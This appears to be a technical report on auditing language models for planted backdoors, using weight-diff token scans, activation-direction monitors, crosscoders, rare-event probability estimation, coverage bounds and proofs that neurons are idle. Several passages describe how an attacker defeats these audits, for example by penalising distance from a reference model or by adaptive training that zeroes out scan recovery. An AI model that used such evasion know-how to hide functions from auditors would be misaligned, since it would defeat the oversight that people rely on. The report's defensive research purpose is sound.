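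The score can also pick out useful prompts from text the suspect model generates. Only one of 512 free generations related to the Harry Potter backdoor, and it was a question about the title of the fourth book. Ranking all 512 by the distance between the two models put this question second, between two strings of numbers. The Haystack scanner relies on the same kind of leaked text, so the two methods could work together.

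An attacker who knows about the method can train the suspect model to stay close to the public model. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this on the Harry Potter backdoor. With the strongest penalty, the Harry Potter group fell from 1st to 86th place, but the payload appeared on only 13% of triggered prompts. Even the weakest penalty cut that share to less than half. The result is encouraging but covers only one backdoor and one form of attack.

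The comparison ranks prompts but doesn't identify any component. The auditor can then ablate each quiet component on the highest-ranking groups of prompts and see whether any component has an effect there. A component that acts on Harry Potter prompts in the suspect, while its counterpart in the reference does nothing, would be a much better lead than one that is merely quiet.

### Reading a trigger token from the weights

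Activation matching needs prompts that come near the trigger. Khilar avoids prompts by looking for the vocabulary token that fine-tuning affected most. If fine-tuning trained a model to detect a word, the change to the early-layer matrices that read the residual stream should act strongly on that word.

For a given layer, let ΔM be a matrix in the suspect minus the same matrix in a clean fine-tune of the same base model. Let x(k) be the vector that token k has become by the time it reaches that layer. The raw score is

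s(k) = average over matrices M of ‖ΔM x(k)‖

Khilar measures x(k) by running the base model on each token after five short openings, such as "In the year". The suspect model never runs, which helps if the auditor doesn't want to execute an untrusted model.

Raw scores are nearly useless, because every fine-tune of a base model tends to act strongly on the same tokens. Even between two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the raw scores have a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore computes the same score for pairs of clean fine-tunes and standardises each token separately:

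z(k) = (s(k) − mean of k's clean scores) / (standard deviation of k's clean scores)

Suppose one token has a raw score of 9.0, and its clean scores have a mean of 8.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Another has a raw score of 2.0, and its clean scores have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The first token is 0.5 standard deviations above its clean mean (z = 0.5) and the second is 10 above (z = 10), so the second is far more suspicious despite its lower raw score. In a direct comparison on three backdoors, the standardised score identified the trigger in all three and the raw score in none. Five clean fine-tunes, plus a sixth as the reference, are enough, and they don't have to be trained on the same task as the suspect model.

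The scan takes each token's highest z across the layers it covers, discards punctuation and short fragments, and returns one token. Khilar tested it on models that answer questions about capital cities correctly unless a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" comes first, in which case they agree with whatever wrong answer the user suggests. Training also included decoys such as "Quartz tally:", which led to honest answers, so the scan could not succeed just by detecting an unusual opening. It returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens.

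The scan returned a token from the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. Khilar fixed the scoring formula before inventing these triggers, which makes the result more convincing than one from a method tuned on its own test cases. But the 14 models contain only six different trigger phrases, all made of two words and a colon. The trigger also appeared in a high proportion of the training examples, 12.5%, and the scan would miss a trigger made of digits because it discards everything except words.

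The same score can also show that a model has some backdoor, if the model's highest z exceeds any seen in clean models. But Khilar found that two of six clean models raised false alarms when trained at an unusually low learning rate. Rescaling each model's weight changes to a typical size removed both alarms. An auditor who doesn't know how a supplier trained a model should expect such differences.

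Attackers who know how the scan works can defeat it. Khilar built two such attacks, and each reduced recovery to zero while leaving a version of the backdoor that worked every time. In one, the trigger still ranked first at some layer of every model, but other tokens ranked above it once the scan combined the layers. Reporting one candidate per layer would have caught these triggers, though Khilar has not measured how many false leads that would add. All these backdoors came from training on poisoned examples. Cryptographers have proved that an attacker who instead constructs the weights directly can make some backdoors undetectable.

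### A trace of the trigger

A scan can find the token without finding the components that carry out the backdoor. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its value in the base model, the attack success rate was still 97%. Restoring those weights should have disabled the backdoor if it depended on them, so the scan had found a trace of training that the backdoor did not need.

One likely reason is the redundancy that Khilar's layer ablations revealed. The scan also reads only every second layer, and only the matrices that take input from the residual stream, so many other changed weights remain after the scanned ones are restored. The scan can also rank a trigger first when it no longer works, as happened in one Qwen model where an attempt to hide the backdoor had accidentally destroyed it.

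The trace is still useful because it supplies a token to test. In six of the development models, deleting the recovered token from every prompt cut the average attack success rate from 100% to 5%. Editing the early layers so they no longer detected the token cut it to 10%. Further fine-tuning on clean data left the rate at 99% in a set of 17 models. The auditor can also measure each quiet component's effect when the token is in the prompt, as with a trigger found by any other search.

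A large weight change is therefore a reason to test a component, and only an ablation on triggered prompts can show what it contributes.

### Watching the directions that changed

Khilar examines what the changed matrices read. Zhong and Raghunathan look at what they write. For each layer, they take the change in two matrices, the attention layer's output projection and the matrix through which neurons add to the residual stream. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits each change into parts:

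ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part reads one direction v and writes another direction u, and σ gives its size. The largest parts show the main new directions that fine-tuning taught the layer to write. The method keeps the 20 largest parts from each matrix, runs ordinary conversations through the suspect model, and records the highest and lowest similarity between the model's activity and each u. If a new input produces a similarity outside any of these ranges, the method raises an alarm and widens that range to include it.

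False alarms become rarer as the ranges stabilize. If inputs arrive in random order, the nth input has at most a 2/n chance of setting a new high or low on a given direction. A 32-layer model has 32 × 2 × 20 = 1,280 directions, so after a million inputs the false-alarm rate is at most about 0.26%.

In eight of nine sets of models with backdoors, the method flagged 93% to 100% of triggered conversations, with false-alarm rates below 1%. It flagged 67% in the ninth set, where the trigger included "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary conversations and had already widened the ranges. Because each direction has its own range, the method can separate a backdoor from safety training, which the single distance could not. It caught at least 98% of triggered prompts in all five Llama 2 models.

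These figures measure detection when somebody uses the trigger. Before release, the auditor has only the conversations at hand, and Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that they can't detect a backdoor if none of those conversations contains a trigger. When they ran a million conversations through three public models and read the most extreme ones, they found benign functions that fine-tuning had added, such as emoji in Qwen 2.5 and prompts for the image generator Midjourney in all three. An auditor would want to recognise these functions before investigating the components behind them.

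### Features that only one model has

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. It describes the activity of both with a single list of features and gives each feature one vector per model, which can have different lengths. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the vectors for feature i in models A and B, the feature's share in A is

share = ‖aᵢ‖ / (‖aᵢ‖ + ‖bᵢ‖)

A share near 0.5 means both models use the feature, and a share near 1 means only A does. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) notes that training favours shared features because they help reconstruct two models instead of one. In its comparison of Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B, even the 500 most Llama-specific features had an average share of only 0.89.

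To fix this, they reserve some features for each model, so that a reserved feature can't help reconstruct the other model. On artificial data where they knew the right answer, this version found more of the concepts that only one model had, but it usually also mislabelled more shared concepts as exclusive. They consider this worthwhile for an audit, because missing a feature is worse than following a false lead. In real models, they found a feature in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, one in Llama for American exceptionalism, and one in gpt-oss-20b for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Strengthening or weakening these features changed the models' answers as expected, except that weakening the American exceptionalism feature had no interpretable effect.

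An auditor can use a crosscoder without guessing the trigger or the payload, but it can only learn features that appear in its training text. Jiralerspong and Bricken used 100 million pairs of activations from web pages and chats, which would almost certainly not include a secret phrase. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports that comparing crosscoders can pick out a sleeper agent's features with a precision-recall score of 0.946 out of 1. That score comes from a crosscoder whose training data included the sleeper agent's examples, which an auditor would rarely have.

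*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) also questions whether crosscoders suit this task, because they model everything that two systems do, but the auditor cares only about the change between them. Khilar also cautions about the share, citing earlier work in which a similar measure was unrelated to a feature's causal importance. As with the scanned weights, the auditor has to intervene on a feature to learn what it does.

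### How the methods fare with size

The longest series of tests on weight comparison comes from TrojAI, the US research programme whose detectors struggled with language models in 2024. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, its final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), concludes that weight analysis works best on smaller models when reference models are available. On large, complex models, the signs of a backdoor become statistically insignificant. A backdoor that altered 1,000 weights would change 0.1% of a model with a million weights but only 0.000014% of one with 7 billion.

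One team trained a simple classifier to separate clean weights from poisoned ones, with and without first subtracting a reference model's weights. On the programme's usual scale, where guessing scores 0.5, subtraction raised the score from 0.90 to 0.97 for question-answering models. It also helped in two of the other five rounds and made no difference in two more. In the remaining round, on object detection, the classifier stayed close to guessing either way, while another team's detector scored 0.93. The first team trained its classifier on 120 to 288 example models per round, far more than an auditor of a single large model could expect to have.

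Evidence from language models supports the same conclusion. Khilar cites a detector for poisoned adapters (small sets of added weights) whose score fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. Khilar's own scan has no results above 0.5 billion parameters, apart from an early test at 1.5 billion in which the raw score ranked the trigger between 370th and 666th. Khilar never ran the standardised version at that size.

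| Method | What the auditor needs | What it returns | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation matching (Haselhorst and colleagues) | A clean model and ordinary prompts | Prompts ranked by suspicion | 9 billion parameters |
| Token scan (Khilar) | The base model and six clean fine-tunes of it | One token | 0.5 billion |
| Changed directions (Zhong and Raghunathan) | The base model and ordinary conversations | An alarm on unusual inputs | 8 billion |
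| Crosscoder (Jiralerspong and Bricken) | Any second model and 100 million paired activations | Features that one model lacks | 20 billion |

The loss of accuracy with size seems to affect mainly the methods that read weights alone. Zhong and Raghunathan also start from weights, but they then run the suspect model, and a triggered input produces a strong signal in a few directions even in a model with 7 billion parameters. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* points out that the methods are hard to compare further because researchers have tested each one on different models, against a different reference and with a different measure. None of the models in the table is close in size to the leading commercial systems.

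### When no clean reference exists

An auditor may have no reference model because the developer trained the suspect model from scratch, or may have one that isn't clean. The Gaperon models, for example, acquired their triggers during pretraining, so comparing a fine-tuned Gaperon model with the original would cancel out the backdoor along with everything else the two share.

A clean model from another family can replace the missing reference, but with a large loss of accuracy. Haselhorst and colleagues repeated two of their tests on Qwen2.5 models with Llama 3.1 8B as the reference. The two families use vectors of different lengths, so the researchers trained an extra layer to translate between them and compared the models at only one depth. Ranking scores fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, compared with 0.28 for chance. For a backdoor that exploits emotional distress, none of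 the ten highest-ranking groups were relevant. Crosscoders can also compare different families, but many of the resulting features will reflect ordinary differences between the two developers' data.

Another option is to analyse the suspect's weights without subtracting anything. Zhong and Raghunathan tried this on the five Llama 2 models, allowing a false-alarm rate of about 10%. The method caught every triggered prompt in two of the models but only 7% in another, which is no better than flagging prompts at random. Without the subtraction, the largest directions reflect everything the model has learned, so they may not include a backdoor, and the auditor can't know beforehand whether they do.

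The auditor can also use the suspect to train reference models. Reese and colleagues describe a method that trains several new "student" models to imitate the suspect, then tests statistically whether their weights differ suspiciously from the suspect's. They count it among the most successful methods when data is scarce. It relies on the same principle as activation matching, since a student trained without the trigger should not acquire the backdoor.

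But a student trained from scratch also lacks any rare benign function that its training text doesn't require. If it differs from the suspect on an uncommon language or obscure grammar, the cause could be a backdoor or just a subject missing from the training text. A difference on such text is informative when the comparison is with a public model, because that model has its own knowledge of these subjects.

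## Calculating how much of the input space testing has covered

Some components may stay inactive through every search and comparison an auditor tries. The auditor can then calculate how much evidence those tests provide. The result is a coverage claim, a statement of which inputs the audit's conclusion holds for and with what confidence.

### The rule of three

Suppose a component's effect exceeds the threshold on a fraction p of the inputs from some source. If the auditor draws n inputs independently from that source, the component stays quiet on all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident, the auditor rules out every value of p that would make such a record less than 5% likely. The largest value left is the solution of

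(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n log(1 − p) = log 0.05 ≈ −3.00. For small p, log(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a component stays inactive on n randomly sampled inputs, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3/n on the share of inputs from the same source that activate it. After 10,000 such inputs, the bound is 0.03%, which still allows 300 activations in a million requests. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes 3 million inputs without an activation.

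The calculation changes when the auditor judges many components at once. Suppose each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B acted on exactly 0.03% of inputs. On average, about 51 of them would stay quiet on all 10,000 inputs by luck. To be 95% confident about all the heads together, the auditor can divide the 5% by 1,024:

p ≈ log(1,024 / 0.05) / 10,000 ≈ 9.93 / 10,000 ≈ 0.1%

This works even if the heads tend to act on the same inputs. The auditor has to divide by the number of heads tested, including those that turned out to be active, because the list of quiet heads comes from the same data. Adding components raises the bound only slightly, to 0.16% for all 524,288 neurons in Rnj-1.

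### What counts as one input

The formula requires independent draws, and the tokens of one document are not independent. Suppose a head acts on every token of Welsh text and nowhere else, and one document in 1,000 is in Welsh. An auditor who runs 1,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each has a 37% chance of seeing no Welsh (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). In that case, counting the million tokens as independent draws gives an upper bound of 0.0003% on how often the head acts, which is more than 300 times below the true rate of 0.1%. Counting documents instead gives a bound of 0.3%, which is above the true rate.

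The same correction applies to published counts of dead neurons. Voita and colleagues tested neurons on about 20 million tokens. If those tokens were independent, a neuron that never fired in the test would have an upper bound of 0.000015% on the share of tokens that activate it. If the text came in passages of 1,000 tokens, the sample would be 20,000 passages, and the bound would be 0.015% of passages. Near-copies of one web page, or chats built from one template, reduce the number of independent draws further.

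The bound also holds only for the source that the auditor sampled. Let M be the largest factor by which any input is more common in real use than in the test source. Then

P(component acts in use) ≤ M × P(component acts in the test source)

M is the largest ratio of an input's frequency in use to its frequency in testing. If M is 20, a bound of 0.03% in testing becomes 0.6% in use. If users send something that the test source can never produce, M is infinite and there is no bound.

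A usable coverage claim specifies the source of the inputs, the unit, the threshold and the replacement value. For example, if none of the listed heads had an effect above 0.01 under mean ablation on 10,000 documents chosen at random from a named collection, then with 95% confidence each head's effect exceeds 0.01 on at most 0.1% of documents in that collection.

### Why a chosen trigger escapes

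Suppose a backdoor responds to three specified tokens at the start of the prompt, and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. In random text where every token is equally likely, the trigger appears there with probability

(1/50,000)³ = 8 × 10⁻¹⁵

After 10,000 quiet inputs, the auditor's bound of 0.03% is correct, but it is more than 37 billion times the true rate. The auditor would need about 370 trillion inputs for a 95% chance of hitting the trigger even once. If the trigger worked anywhere in a 1,000-token document, the probability per document would rise about a thousandfold, to 8 × 10⁻¹², but testing would still be very unlikely to find it.

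Real text isn't uniform, so a phrase made of common words would appear more often, but an attacker has good reason to avoid them. As in the two-neuron example, someone who knows the trigger can use it in every request.

### Testing every short trigger

For very short triggers, the auditor can skip sampling and try them all. The times below assume a vocabulary of 50,000, one surrounding prompt, one position and 1,000 tests a second.

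| Tokens in the trigger | Possible triggers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 50 seconds |
| 2, in order | 2.5 billion | 29 days |
| 3, in order | 125 trillion | About 4,000 years |

Testing all pairs takes a lot of computing but is feasible for a small model. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) ran about 4.3 billion random inputs for each of eight kinds of text through each of three transformers with one to four layers. A large model would need far more computing for the same number of runs.

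An exhaustive test leaves no sampling error, but it covers only the inputs on the list. Hussain, Rabin and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Trojans in Neural Models of Source Code*, point out that the tokens of a trigger need not be consecutive. If two tokens could occupy any two of 20 positions, covering the 2.5 billion pairs would take 475 billion tests. The survey also describes two kinds of trigger that a list of token strings doesn't cover: those whose content varies from one poisoned example to the next, and those that consist of a change to the program, such as a renamed variable.

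Liu and Zhang (2026), in *TokenScanner*, achieve full coverage of single tokens in another kind of model. They scan LoRAs, small sets of weights that people download and add to an image generator to teach it a style or a subject. The scanner puts every token in the vocabulary into four templates, such as "a photo of" followed by the token, and measures how strongly the added weights respond:

score(w) = median of ‖ΔW_K h(w)‖ × ‖ΔW_V h(w)‖

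Here h(w) is the vector for token w, and ΔW_K and ΔW_V are the LoRA's changes to the key and value matrices through which the prompt influences the image. The median is over layers and templates. If the LoRA also changes the generator's text encoder, the scanner measures how far each token's vector moves. The scanner doesn't generate any images, so scanning the whole vocabulary takes between 0.4 and 3.4 seconds.

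The scanner flagged 96.55% of 840 LoRAs with backdoors and 10.95% of 840 ordinary ones. A token from the trigger was among its top five candidates in 99.4% of cases. The verdict is therefore uncertain even when the scan covers every token, because the score is only a proxy for the payload. Liu and Zhang found that a trigger generally ranks higher when a larger share of training prompts contain it, so the trigger of a backdoor with few training examples may rank low. With the trigger "pass=9071", high scores spread over more than 900 similar tokens, and detection was worse until they changed a setting. They also counted a hit when the scan returned any one token of a longer trigger, so an auditor would still have to reconstruct the rest.

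### Estimating probabilities too small to count

Counting hits can't distinguish a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰, because both almost always produce zero hits. Wu and Hilton compared methods for estimating rates too low to measure by counting. They estimated the probability that a small transformer would choose a given token as its next one. They picked tokens with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and allowed each method 65,536 runs, too few for counting to work. An auditor could apply the same methods to the event "this component's effect exceeds the threshold".

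**Importance sampling** draws inputs from a different source, one that makes the event more common, and gives each hit less weight to compensate. If input x has probability p(x) in the original source and q(x) in the new one, then

P(event) = average over inputs x from the new source of [p(x)/q(x)] × hit(x)

where hit(x) is 1 if the event occurs and 0 otherwise. Suppose a component acts only when a certain token comes first, which happens once in 50,000 inputs. The auditor draws 1,000 inputs from a source that puts this token first 10% of the time. About 100 of them activate the component, and each counts as (1/50,000)/(1/10) = 0.0002. The estimate is 100 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.00002, or one in 50,000, which is correct. Plain sampling would have had only a 2% chance of seeing a single activation.

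It is hard to find a source that favours the right token. Wu and Hilton use gradients for this, and one of their two versions adapts Greedy Coordinate Gradient. When the search finds no activating input, the estimate is zero. They give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, which is a scrambled code. No feasible search will find an input that produces a given hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to work out by treating the output as random.

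**Activation extrapolation** estimates an event's probability without searching for an input that causes it. In Wu and Hilton's main version, the auditor records the model's final internal vector on a set of ordinary inputs, splits each vector into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. With 65,536 inputs, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial vectors, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the event. The method assumes the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

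A simpler version fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, but it barely beat guessing a constant. That poor result is a good reason not to trust the same method to estimate the probability that a silent ReLU neuron will fire. For example, if the sum inside the ReLU averages −6 with a standard deviation of 1, the method would estimate that probability at about one in a billion.

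Wu and Hilton found importance sampling the most accurate. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison on the same models and ranked the methods differently. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while recombining vectors gave estimates that were too high. The scoring probably explains much of the disagreement. Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities before scoring them, which removed the zeros. An auditor doesn't know the true probabilities, so can't make that adjustment.

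Parulekar and Liu propose a third method, **multilevel splitting**, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. Let s be the target token's score minus the highest score among the other tokens, so the event is s ≥ 0. For rising levels L₁, L₂ and so on,

P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ 0 given the level before)

The method estimates a very small probability by multiplying larger ones that are easy to measure. For example, nine steps with a probability of 1/10 each give one in a billion. The method starts from a population of internal vectors, discards those with the lowest scores, copies the rest, and shifts the copies at random while keeping their scores above the current level. It then raises the level and repeats. The shifts follow a distribution fitted to the model's ordinary activity, with heavier tails than a normal distribution.

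This method was less biased than recombination, but its errors varied more from token to token. It usually scored better when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, but recombination scored better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily, because it tends to overestimate. An auditor worried about missing a hidden function therefore has a reason to prefer recombination. Parulekar and Liu warn that their estimates aren't certified bounds, and that splitting can reach internal vectors that no text would produce. The "true" values in these experiments are also rough. At a probability of one in a billion, 4.3 billion runs yield about four hits, which leaves an error of around 48%.

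### Forecasting from the worst cases seen

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the fact that language models usually choose their words partly at random. A query that has never produced a harmful answer still has some probability p of producing one, and they call this its elicitation probability. They convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test set:

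log(1/n) = aψ + b

Here 1/n is the share of queries that score at least ψ, and a and b are fitted parameters. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, predicts a line like this for many distributions.

Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 queries, and p is 10⁻⁶ at the cutoff for the top 1% and 10⁻⁴ at the cutoff for the top 0.1%. The exponent is divided by 1.5 when the query is ten times rarer. If this trend continues, the worst query in 10,000 will have an exponent of about −4/1.5 ≈ −2.7, or a probability of 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 will have a probability of about 1.7%.

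When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast misuse across 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They tested forecasts across at most three orders of magnitude, and they assume that deployment queries come from the same source as test queries.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes how to estimate elicitation probabilities from fewer samples. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely next token, but it complied at least once with 74.0% of them when given 10,000 random attempts at each. The method steers the model towards harmful answers and uses importance sampling to correct for the steering. This needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples, provided the steered model can produce every answer that the original can. It also requires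 examples of the harm to build the steering vector. The method estimates the probability of rare answers to a prompt the auditor already has, which is a different problem from finding a rare prompt.

### Whether these estimates would reveal a backdoor

Each method replaces missing observations with an assumption about the rare cases, and a planted function can violate it.

| Method | Assumption about the rare cases | Effect of a planted function |
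|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling (Wu and Hilton) | A search can reach them | An exact password gives the search nothing to follow, so the estimate is zero |
| Recombined vectors (Wu and Hilton) | They are new mixtures of parts that ordinary inputs already produce | A component that was silent on every sample supplies no part to mix |
| Multilevel splitting (Parulekar and Liu) | They lie in the tail of a distribution fitted to ordinary activity | The fit has almost no spread in a direction that only the trigger uses |
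| Extreme-value forecast (Jones and colleagues) | The highest scores rise steadily as queries are added | The payload's probability jumps from near 0 to near 1, with no rise beforehand |
| Steered sampling (Angell and colleagues) | The steered model can give the same answers as the original | The estimate is accurate, but for a prompt without the trigger |

None of these experiments involved a planted backdoor, so the last column is inferred from how the methods work. It is probably too pessimistic for backdoors with inexact triggers, like those that Bullwinkel and colleagues found, because a search or a forecast could detect the response to part of a trigger.

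Wu and Hilton suggest choosing a test source broad enough to give every input the model could receive in use a nonzero probability, then estimating the probability of a catastrophic output. In principle, this solves the problem of the infinite M. But in uniform random text the three-token trigger has a probability of 8 × 10⁻¹⁵, about 125,000 times smaller than that of the rarest event they tested their methods on.

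### Neuron coverage

Software engineers often judge a set of tests by code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced a version for neural networks called neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test input. This seems to be what an auditor of quiet components needs to measure.

Reported neuron coverage varies widely. In *DeepXplore*, 10,000 images of handwritten digits covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered nearly 100%, and adds that networks can still behave incorrectly on unusual inputs after coverage is complete.

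Suppose neuron A fires on half the test inputs and neuron B on the other half, and a payload appears only when both fire together. Coverage is 100%, even though the tests have never triggered the payload. With twenty neurons, a single input can be enough for full coverage, but there are about a million combinations of on and off.

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is neuron coverage a meaningful measure for testing deep neural networks?*, tested whether raising coverage makes tests better. They took existing attack algorithms, which look for inputs that a network gets wrong, and added a term to make them activate more neurons as well. The resulting tests found fewer defects, looked less natural and pushed the network towards a narrower range of answers. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes related work in which retraining networks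 on tests chosen for coverage raised coverage without a corresponding improvement in the networks' quality.

These studies tested whether coverage helps find mistakes in image classifiers. They didn't directly test whether it helps find backdoors, but they give no reason to be reassured by a high coverage percentage.

NLC, a newer measure, has other problems. It scores a test set by how widely the neurons' outputs spread. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding tests can lower this score. If a neuron outputs 10 and −10 on two tests, the variance is 100, and adding tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. NLC's designers proposed counting only the tests that raise the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests, by up to 10.42% in the paper's experiments. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester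 can't tell from the score when to stop.

The useful output of a coverage run is the list of neurons that never fired. The auditor can apply the rule of three to each one, which gives a clearer result than any overall percentage.

### Neurons that almost never switch

A very low activation rate isn't suspicious by itself, because ordinary training can produce it. The evidence comes from cryptographers who try to copy a network by querying it. They can't recover a neuron's weights directly until a query makes the neuron switch on or off. In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) call a neuron dead at level ε if, on inputs from a given source, it fires with probability at most ε, and persistent if it is off with probability at most ε.

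Researchers trained five networks to classify digits and five to classify items of clothing, each with 20 layers and 256 ReLU neurons per hidden layer. Average accuracy was 94.7% on digits and 84.8% on clothing, and nobody had planted hidden functions in the networks. In each layer, the researchers measured the lowest probability of firing among the neurons and the lowest probability of being off. Both fell exponentially with depth.

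Suppose the lowest firing probability of any neuron is 10% in the first layer and falls by a factor of three with each further layer. By layer 20 it is about 9 × 10⁻¹¹, and an auditor would need about 35 billion inputs for a 95% chance of seeing the neuron with that probability fire at least once.

Persistent neurons are easy to overlook in an audit because their output is nearly constant, which makes them look quiet under mean ablation. A hidden function could work by switching such a neuron off, and an auditor who searches only for inputs that make silent neurons fire would miss it.

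The exponential fall may not carry over to language models. Ito et al. fed their networks random noise instead of images, and those networks have no residual stream, so each layer receives only the previous layer's output. Voita et al. and Dewulf et al. found dead neurons mostly in the early layers of language models, whereas a steady fall with depth would lead us to expect more of them in the later layers.

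When a neuron never switched, Ito and colleagues conclude only that its probability of switching was below what their sample could detect. Even after a billion inputs without a switch, the rate could still be 3 × 10⁻⁹. Only a bound derived from the weights that holds for every input could show that the rate is zero.

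## Proving that a component can never act, and the limits of proof

The simplest proof from the weights needs only the range of each input to a neuron. The auditor gives every input with a positive weight its highest value and every input with a negative weight its lowest. The result is an upper limit on the pre-activation, the sum inside the ReLU:

largest pre-activation = b + Σ (positive weight × highest input) + Σ (negative weight × lowest input)

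The two example neurons take the sum 2x₁ − x₂ + b. The limit is −0.1 when b = −2.1 and +0.1 when b = −1.9, so the first neuron is idle on every input. This proof uses no samples and has no confidence level.

In a deeper layer, the sum may never reach its limit of +0.1. Suppose earlier layers compute both inputs from one quantity t between 0 and 1, so that x₁ = x₂ = t. The sum is then 2t − t − 1.9 = t − 1.9, which never rises above −0.9, so the second neuron is dead too. The interval bound is still +0.1 because it lets the two inputs vary separately. Verification researchers call such a bound sound but incomplete, because a negative limit proves that a neuron can never fire, but a positive limit doesn't prove that it can.

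### What normalisation guarantees in a transformer

An interval bound needs input ranges to start from, and in a transformer the normalisation step supplies them. Before each attention layer and each block of neurons, most current models rescale the residual stream vector r, which has d entries:

x = r / √(average of the squared entries of r)

The squared entries of x average 1, so they add up to d, and the length of x is √d. (The small constant that models add to avoid dividing by zero can only make x shorter.) In a model with d = 4,096, no text can make x longer than 64. The older LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean, has the same limit. Models then multiply each entry by a learned gain, which the auditor can fold into the weights that multiply x.

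The dot product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths, so a neuron's pre-activation w·x + b is at most ‖w‖√d + b. An attention head's output is a weighted average of value vectors, so it can't be longer than the longest of them. If ‖W_VO‖ is the most that the head's combined value and output matrix can stretch a vector, a head without biases adds a vector of length at most ‖W_VO‖√d to the residual stream, whatever it attends to.

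| Component | Largest possible output | What a proof of idleness requires |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU neuron | ‖w‖√d + b, or zero if that is negative | b ≤ −‖w‖√d |
| Gated neuron, SiLU(g·x) × (u·x) | ‖g‖ × ‖u‖ × d | g or u close to zero |
| Attention head | ‖W_VO‖√d | W_VO close to zero |

With d = 4,096 and weights of length 1, a ReLU neuron needs a bias of −64 or lower to pass. Many current models, including the Llama family, give their neurons no bias, so the limit is ‖w‖√d, which is positive unless every weight is zero. A more careful calculation wouldn't lower this limit, because a vector of length √d that points the same way as w reaches it. Half of all directions make a ReLU neuron without a bias fire. To certify such a neuron, an auditor would have to show that no text ever moves x into that half, which depends on all the earlier layers.

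Some dead neurons may still pass, because weight decay keeps shrinking a neuron that gets no other updates. After enough training, its weights can become tiny, which makes the limit tiny too.

It is harder to prove that a quiet expert can never act. A router usually scores each expert with a dot product between x and a vector for that expert. If the 128 vectors are linearly independent, which is almost certain when each has far more than 128 entries, then for any expert, some x gives that expert a positive score and all the others zero. So unless the router also adds a bias to each score, normalisation alone is never enough to prove that an expert stays unused.

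### Small outputs that later layers enlarge

A proved limit on the size of a component's output doesn't limit its effect, which also depends on the length of the residual stream. In the same model, a head with ‖W_VO‖ = 0.0001 adds a vector of length at most 0.0064. This is trivial if the residual stream has length 100. If the stream has length 0.01, the next normalisation step magnifies both, and the head's contribution can become a large part of the following layer's input.

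The missing quantity is a Lipschitz constant L, the largest ratio between a change in the final output and the change in the residual stream that caused it:

effect ≤ L × largest output

*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) bounds how far an attention module's output can move. This bound gives a guarantee about the classifier's answer only when combined with a Lipschitz bound on the part that follows the module and a large enough margin between the answers.

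The easiest way to get L in a deep model is to multiply together one constant per layer. If each of 31 later layers could at most double a change, L would be 2³¹, or about 2.1 billion, and the bound on the head's effect would be about 14 million. The real effect is probably tiny, but the bound is too loose to show that. A component whose output is exactly zero avoids the problem, since later layers have nothing to enlarge.

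### Exact proofs for small ReLU networks

A tighter method accounts for how a neuron's inputs depend on each other. Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam (2020), in *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks*, call a ReLU neuron stably inactive if its output is zero on every valid input. They test for this by computing the exact maximum of the neuron's pre-activation with mixed-integer linear programming, in which some variables may only be 0 or 1. Each earlier neuron has one such variable, which represents whether it is off or on. The solver can stop as soon as it proves that the maximum is negative.

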